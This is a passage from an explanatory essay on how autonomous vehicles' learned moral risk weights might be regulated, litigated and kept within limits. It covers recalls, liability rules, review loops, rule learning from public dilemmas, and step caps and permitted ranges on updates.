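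A recall can be quick when the remedy is a software update. Tesla used one to remove rolling stops, and Waymo used one to correct how its cars behaved around school buses. In both cases, the cars were breaking traffic laws. A weight that shifts risk without breaking any law would be much harder to call a defect. The imaginary Fleet B injured 55 cyclists where human drivers injured 50, so NHTSA might argue that it put cyclists at unreasonable risk. If the fleet had injured 45, the company could reply that its cars were safer than human drivers for everybody, even if a different weight would have reduced the number to 20.

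Recalls also work better with release updates than with online learning. To issue a recall, a company lists the vehicles that have the faulty software. If each car had learned its own weights, the company would first have to find out which cars' weights had crossed a dangerous threshold.

This arrangement is unlikely to change soon. Sidley expects that the United States "almost certainly will not" write the UN text into its regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence of safety. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state rules with a federal framework. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on improving cars after deployment, and the agency will accept comments until 31 July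 2027.

### Authorisation in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation to drive itself, in addition to type approval. The act requires safety principles that aim for driving at least as safe as that of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, and the regulator can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle stops meeting the requirements.

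This system suits a car whose priorities change better than a single inspection does, because the company's duty continues for as long as the car is authorised. But Gardner explains that the government still has to write secondary legislation and guidance on approval, authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring in use. Those rules could settle whether changing the car's risk weights requires a new authorisation.

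### Who answers for a learned weight?

Suppose the weight a car gives to its passengers' risk rises from 0.60 to 0.65 after a survey. The car then goes straight and kills a pedestrian, when it would have swerved under the old weight. The pedestrian's family might blame the owner, the manufacturer, the regulator or the people who answered the survey.

The family may be able to get compensation without settling this. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes, even if they weren't at fault, and must have insurance. In Britain, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer may reduce what it pays an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. An owner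 who has done neither has little control over a weight the manufacturer learned.

The manufacturer is the most natural party to hold liable, because it decided that the car would learn the risk weight, chose the method and could have tested the result. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive supports this. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product was defective has to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. The manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that the car was safe when sold if the defect came from software or an update within its control.

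An American court might compare the car with its previous version. In many states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative was available. Last month's weight is an obvious candidate, since the company had already sold cars with it. In the worked example, the old weight would have put the passenger at a 50% risk of death, and the new one puts the pedestrian at a 90% risk. The manufacturer could not defend the new weight as safer overall. It could only say that the public wanted it, and a court might well hold that survey results do not excuse an unreasonable design.

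Criminal law is harder, because it usually requires a person who was at fault. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because their makers may not be able to predict what they will do. The gap is small with a release update, because somebody at the company approved the weight of 0.65. With online learning, nobody approved that figure, but somebody decided to let the car change its weights unchecked, and that decision may have been negligent if the danger was foreseeable.

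A regulator that approved the update shares the moral responsibility, but victims usually find it hard to sue a public authority over an approval. The regulator can at least be held politically accountable.

It makes little sense to hold survey respondents liable for what a car does. One person's answer hardly changes the average, and respondents cannot know how the car will act on the result. Few people would take part if they could be sued for an honest answer. A manufacturer should therefore not be able to pass its responsibility to them by describing the weights as the community's choice.

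### Two crashes on either side of an update

If an update on Monday night raised the passenger weight above the threshold in the worked example, a car that would have swerved to spare a pedestrian on Monday would go straight and kill one in the same situation on Tuesday. The victim's family could reasonably ask why she deserved less protection than someone who crossed the road a day earlier.

Different treatment over time is not always unfair. If an update improves the brakes, people hit before the update are unluckier than people who step into the road after it, but nobody would want the company to withhold it for the sake of equality. Laws also change on particular dates, so when a city lowers a speed limit, driving at 30 mph may be legal on Friday and an offence on Monday.

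A change in the law has a public reason, though, and people can usually find out about it beforehand. A new risk weight might come with neither a public reason nor advance notice. If the weight rose because a legislature had debated the matter, the company could give the family a reason, even if they rejected it. It would have no good reason to give if the weight rose only because 280 people happened to answer differently in March than in February. Announcing each change and its date would let people object in time, but it would not justify a change caused by sampling error.

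Two versions of the software may also be on the road at once. Waymo's school-bus fix took 12 days to reach every affected car. A gradual rollout makes sense for a repair, because engineers can stop if something goes wrong. But when an update changes priorities, a pedestrian's protection depends for days on which car they meet. The company could install the new weights in advance and switch them on everywhere at the same time, but a mistake would then affect the entire fleet. If each car learned separately, the differences between cars might never disappear.

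Someone harmed before an update could also try to use it as evidence that the old weight was defective. Under the new European directive, a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better version came later, and American federal courts generally exclude later improvements as proof of an earlier defect. Otherwise, companies would have a reason not to improve their products. The restriction makes particular sense for learned weights, because a change in public opinion does not show that the previous weight was wrong.

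### What a court would need to know

A court cannot work out a car's weights from what the car did. If a car went straight and killed a pedestrian, it may have given its passengers' safety a questionably high weight, or it may have used acceptable weights but underestimated the risk to the pedestrian.

Existing rules provide some of the evidence needed to establish which weights a car was using. The UN draft that Sidley describes requires cars to store safety-related data in a standard, tamper-protected format, with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret it. German law requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store data that include the software version. Regulation No. 156 also provides for a number identifying the approved software. If the weights change only through release updates, the version number is enough to recover them, as long as the manufacturer keeps a copy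 of each version. But with online learning, two cars could have the same version number and different weights.

To reconstruct the decision, a court would need records of:

- the weights and cost function in force at that moment
- the probabilities and harms that the car estimated for each manoeuvre
- the software version and the time at which that car received it
- the surveys or crash data behind the weights, and the method for combining them
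- the people who approved the change and the tests they relied on

A car can easily store its moral weights. Three of them take up about 24 bytes, so recording them ten times a second would use less than a megabyte an hour. A neural network such as the Ethical Decision Head has no separate moral weights to record, so the manufacturer would have to keep the whole network. One with ten million parameters takes up about 40 megabytes, and saving a copy after each of 1,000 trips would require 40 gigabytes, which is manageable. But a court would then have to rerun the network on the car's sensor data to find out which action it selected, and might still not learn the reason for that selection.

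The European directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep evidence, though they may be reluctant to keep anything that could be used against them. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer that could not produce its weights might therefore lose a case even if the weights would have shown that the car was not defective.

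## How could updating be kept within limits?

A record of a car's weights helps a court after somebody has been hurt, but to prevent the harm, people have to check a new weight before any car uses it. Researchers have proposed two procedures for this. One includes public consultation and review throughout the car's development. The other turns the public's answers into written rules that experts can read and reject. Engineers can add numerical limits to either procedure, such as a maximum size for each update.

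### Four loops

The Socio-Technological Feedback Loop, or SOTEF loop, comes from researchers in the Netherlands, including Nadisha-Marie Aliman, Leon Kester and Chloe Gros. Despite its name, it is a review procedure, not a feedback loop in which a car distorts its own data. The fullest account is by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, who wrote it for military systems. It has four loops that run at different speeds. For a car, they might look like this:

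| Loop | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (slowest) | Set laws, standards and principles | Forbid weighting lives by age |
| Design | Turn principles and public values into requirements | Survey residents and choose a passenger weight |
| Development | Build the system and test it | Program the weight and run simulations |
| Operation (fastest) | Configure, use and monitor the system | Log complaints about close passes |

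Each loop constrains the faster ones and receives feedback from them. Suppose cyclists complain that the cars pass too close. Developers first check whether the cars misjudge distances. If the cars judge them correctly, designers survey residents again and may change a weight, or add a term for fear if the planner has none. If the law allows passes that residents find unacceptable, the complaint goes to legislators.

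In *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) assign the process to a team of lawyers, legislators, ethicists, engineers, users and campaign groups. The team lists the harms the system might cause, agrees on values and goals, and decides whether to give the system a mathematical model of harm. It tests the result before approving it and repeats the check periodically. If the model doesn't cover a situation, a human operator has to take over. A robotaxi has no driver to do that, so it would need a safe default, such as braking.

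In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024), Gros, Kester and colleagues want cars to keep their moral priorities in an explicit goal function, separate from the software that detects objects and predicts movements. Developers would be responsible for the car's technical performance, while regulators would oversee its goals and check the public's input against the law. This would exclude software like the Ethical Decision Head, whose priorities are spread through a neural network.

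### Augmented utilitarianism

The ethical framework behind the loop is augmented utilitarianism. Classical utilitarianism judges an action by its outcome. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, object that an AI told to make everyone flourish could then succeed by secretly killing people until only a few flourishing survivors remained. They want to score the whole transition instead. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), the same two researchers write this as

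U_x(s, a, s′)

Here, s is the starting situation, a is the action, s′ is the outcome and x is the person judging them. Suppose one car breaks a cyclist's arm after sliding on ice, and another does the same after running a red light. The injuries are identical, but people may score the second transition lower because of what the car did.

Aliman and Kester call their framework non-normative because society chooses the goal. The framework identifies what a society should want a machine to do if the society's goal is to maximise expected utility. That goal is contentious, because a cyclist who believes she has a right not to bear extra danger may not want the car to maximise any total. Somebody also still has to decide whose scores to add up.

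Another suggestion is to let people experience possible futures in virtual reality before scoring them, since people are bad at predicting their own reactions. For example, a driver could experience a car passing too close from a cyclist's position. But students who saw traffic scenes as animations gave different ratings from students who saw drawings, so the simulation itself might bias the scores.

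The researchers would combine everyone's scores into one goal function and check it against society's well-being over time. This check might expose a disastrous goal function, but not a slightly wrong weight. Suppose an update spares one resident in 100,000 an injury that would have lowered their life satisfaction by three points on a ten-point scale. The city's average would rise by 0.00003 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, a survey of 10,000 residents has a standard error of 0.02, which is hundreds of times larger than that rise.

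### What has been tested

For cars, the researchers have tested part of the design loop through the survey of 87 people on which the ethical goal function is based. Gros and colleagues plan to show people simulated decisions based on that function, explain which attributes had priority, and ask whether they agree. If people keep disagreeing, the researchers could add attributes or let existing ones interact. They have not yet reported a full cycle, in which feedback changes a weight and people then judge the revised car. Elands and colleagues described the loop in 2023 as "still heavily under research".

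According to the 2024 paper, a large, representative sample should produce an exhaustive list of morally relevant attributes. The later survey gives some reason to doubt this. Only 19% of participants said its six attributes completely defined the car's decision, while 48% said "maybe". But most of the additions participants proposed were broader versions of existing attributes or ones the researchers had dropped for simplicity, so the list may be more complete than these answers imply.

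### Rules that people can read

If a passenger weight moves from 0.50 to 0.52, nobody can tell from the number which judgments moved it. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, would learn rules instead:

1. Experts choose the considerations that conflict, such as passengers' safety and pedestrians' safety.
2. Researchers write vignettes, which are short cases that set these considerations against each other.
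3. Members of the public choose an action in each vignette.
4. An algorithm finds a rule that reproduces the majority's choices.
5. Engineers put the rule into software, and policymakers get a readable version.

The fourth step uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical conditions that fit a set of examples. The algorithm starts with a rule that accepts every option, then adds conditions until the rule accepts none that the majority rejected. If this excludes some of the majority's choices, the algorithm adds an alternative set of conditions to cover them.

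The researchers tried the method on invented answers and then on about 15,500 answers that roughly 1,200 people gave to 16 Moral Machine dilemmas. In all 16, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally. In one, the majority chose to save a boy who was crossing legally, which meant killing two girls who were crossing illegally.

The algorithm compares scores. In the first dilemma, swerving saves two men who are crossing legally and scores 2 for legality, while staying on course saves a woman who is crossing illegally and scores −1. The rule learned from the public accepts an option that meets either set of conditions:

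| Score compared with the other option's | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | At most 2 lower | At most 2 lower |
| Young people | At most 1 lower | At most 1 lower |
| Women | At most 3 lower | No condition |
| Men | No condition | At least 2 higher |

Because the rule is short, a reader can spot its faults. It mentions sex, although a condition on legality alone would have reproduced all 16 choices. It also leaves out the number of people. If the car must kill either two women or one man, and all three are adults crossing legally, the rule accepts both options equally. This problem arose because legality differed in every vignette, so nobody had to say what should matter when legality is the same for both options.

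The readable version for policymakers also has a fault. A second algorithm condenses the choices into a single set of conditions, which Awad and colleagues say is consistent with all the examples, but both options in the first dilemma satisfy these conditions. The preprint's worked table appears to use the invented answers by mistake. With the public's answers, the same algorithm produces the expected policy of sparing people who cross legally. Such a mistake would be much harder to find in a neural network.

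This procedure gives the public less power than applying a poll directly would. Experts decide which considerations people may trade against each other, and the public breaks ties when experts cannot agree. The algorithm also learns only the majority's verdict on each vignette, so a 51% majority has the same effect as a 99% majority. Awad and colleagues accept that the experts' choice of considerations is debatable and often biased. They suggest that citizens could help make that choice, but leave the details to future work.

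### Five technical limits

Engineers could limit updates in five ways, whichever method supplies the new estimate:

- Hard constraints are rules that learning may not change, whatever the data say.
- A permitted range gives each weight a lowest and a highest value.
- A step cap limits how far a weight can move in one release.
- In a trial run, cars calculate what they would do with the new weights while the old ones stay in control.
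- If the release causes problems, engineers return the fleet to the previous version.

The ethical goal function already has a hard constraint, which is that the car always chooses the action in the lower harm group. Such rules create sharp boundaries. If the boundary were a 1% chance of severe injury, the car would choose an action with a 0.9% chance over one with a 1.1% chance, even if the first involved running a red light. A small forecasting error could reverse the choice. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that cars may misclassify borderline situations.

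Trial runs work best for everyday driving. If a choice between a passenger's life and a pedestrian's arises once in 100 million miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would probably not face one in a month. It would pass thousands of cyclists in that time, and engineers could see how often the new weights would have moved a car closer to them. But the cars never take the new path during a trial, so engineers cannot see how cyclists would react to it.

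Engineers can restore the previous weights more easily if the weights are kept separate from the rest of the software. Otherwise, undoing a bad weight could also undo a fix to the braking software. Engineers should decide before an update what would make them reverse it, and they cannot rely on crash counts, because most changes would take too long to show up in them.

### One update from start to finish

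Suppose the current passenger weight is 0.50 and a survey estimates that the public wants 0.58. With a step size of 0.5, the update rule proposes

0.50 + 0.5 × (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.54

A step cap of 0.02 reduces this to 0.52. The permitted range is 0.40 to 0.60, so 0.52 can go forward. Engineers then run both weights through the test scenarios, including these four:

| Passenger's risk of death if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk of death if it goes straight | Choice at 0.50 | Choice at 0.52 |
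|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | Swerve | Swerve |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | Swerve | Swerve |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | Swerve | Go straight |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | Go straight | Go straight |

The reviewers see every scenario in which the car's choice changes, here only the third. In it, the car would now expose a pedestrian to a 52% risk of death to spare its passenger a 50% risk. Without the cap, the weight would have gone to 0.54 and the choice in the second scenario would have changed too.

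The update changes the car's choice whenever the pedestrian's risk exceeds the passenger's by less than about 8.3%. Because the formula is this simple, engineers can generate cases throughout that range, and the reviewers need not depend on scenarios that somebody happened to think of.

If the reviewers approve, the new weight goes into a trial run and then a release. If the next survey also gives 0.58, the rule yields 0.55, but the cap limits the new weight to 0.54. The reviewers may well refuse the first update, though, since European type-approval rules seem to forbid any passenger weight above 0.5 in an emergency. If the rules do forbid it, the range has to end at 0.50 and this survey cannot change the weight.

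### Who sets the range?

If the range ends at 0.60, the car always swerves in the original worked example, regardless of survey results. Whoever sets the range therefore makes a larger moral decision than the survey respondents do.

Allowing any weight is also a moral decision, so this objection is not a good reason to do without a range. A range can also stop a slow drift that a step cap would only delay. In the earlier drift model, an upper limit of 0.60 would have kept the car from reaching the threshold of about 0.643. The objection is a reason for a legislature to set the range in public, as it might when deciding which preferences are too unjust to count.

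### When caution protects the wrong weight

A step cap slows good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the passenger weight is 0.60, and residents conclude that this is unfair to pedestrians and ask for 0.50. With the same step size and cap and a release every three months, the weight takes a year to reach 0.52, and pedestrians bear the extra risk in the meantime.

Engineers could allow larger steps when a change protects people outside the car, but this would turn chance errors into a bias. If surveys alternate between 0.40 and 0.60, and the cap applies only to increases, the weight eventually alternates between 0.42 and 0.44, although the surveys average 0.50. It would be better to let a court or regulator replace an unjust weight immediately, and to keep the cap for changes based on surveys.

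### Captured panels

A review panel can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it should oversee. Manufacturers would probably supply much of its evidence, including the risk forecasts and test scenarios. A captured panel could shift the weight without approving anything outrageous. If survey results vary by chance around 0.50, and the panel approves increases but finds reasons to postpone decreases, the weight will gradually rise while public opinion stays the same.

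Elands and colleagues note that no institution yet judges whether a team adequately represents everyone with a stake, and they expect the government to choose the members. Publishing every refusal with its reasons would help outsiders notice if the refusals tended to favor one side. A city could also choose some members by lot and replace them regularly. This would make it harder for companies to build relationships with members, but new members would depend more on experts to explain the evidence.

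### Compared with legislation and fixed weights

A legislature could set the weights and review them every few years. Suppose the public's preferred passenger weight rises steadily from 0.50 to 0.58 over a decade. A fixed weight of 0.50 ends up 0.08 too low. If lawmakers match the weight to public opinion every five years, the gap grows to 0.04 before each review. The gap settles at about 0.01 with yearly updates and a step size of 0.5.

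Frequent updates follow opinion more closely, but the advantage is small. Just before the first five-year review, the legislated weight is 0.50 and the public wants 0.54. The two weights lead to different choices only when the pedestrian's risk exceeds the passenger's by less than about 17%. The slower legislative process gives residents a public debate and representatives they can vote out. Lawmakers can also correct an unjust weight in one step or require a new term in the cost function, which an update rule cannot do.

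Legislation works this way only if lawmakers return to the subject. Heijnen and colleagues observe that committees and debates on AI are often one-time exercises, and that lessons from particular systems reach lawmakers haphazardly, depending on events. A law could require a review every five years but couldn't ensure that the review was serious. Carmakers can also lobby legislators, much as they can influence a panel.

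Setting weights by hand instead of learning them from data protects them from survey errors and feedback from biased samples, and leaves engineers only one set to test. People can still change the weights deliberately. A fixed passenger weight of 0.50 also rests on the moral argument that every life counts equally, which a survey result of 0.58 does not refute. No number is as obvious for the equality weight, or for how much delay a car should accept to give a cyclist more room, so public input has more to contribute to those choices.

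The procedures also differ when nobody pays attention. If an update goes ahead unless the panel objects, a careless panel will let the weights drift, while a careless legislature will leave them as they are, even if they are unjust. Requiring the panel's explicit approval for each release would make its procedure more like the legislature's.
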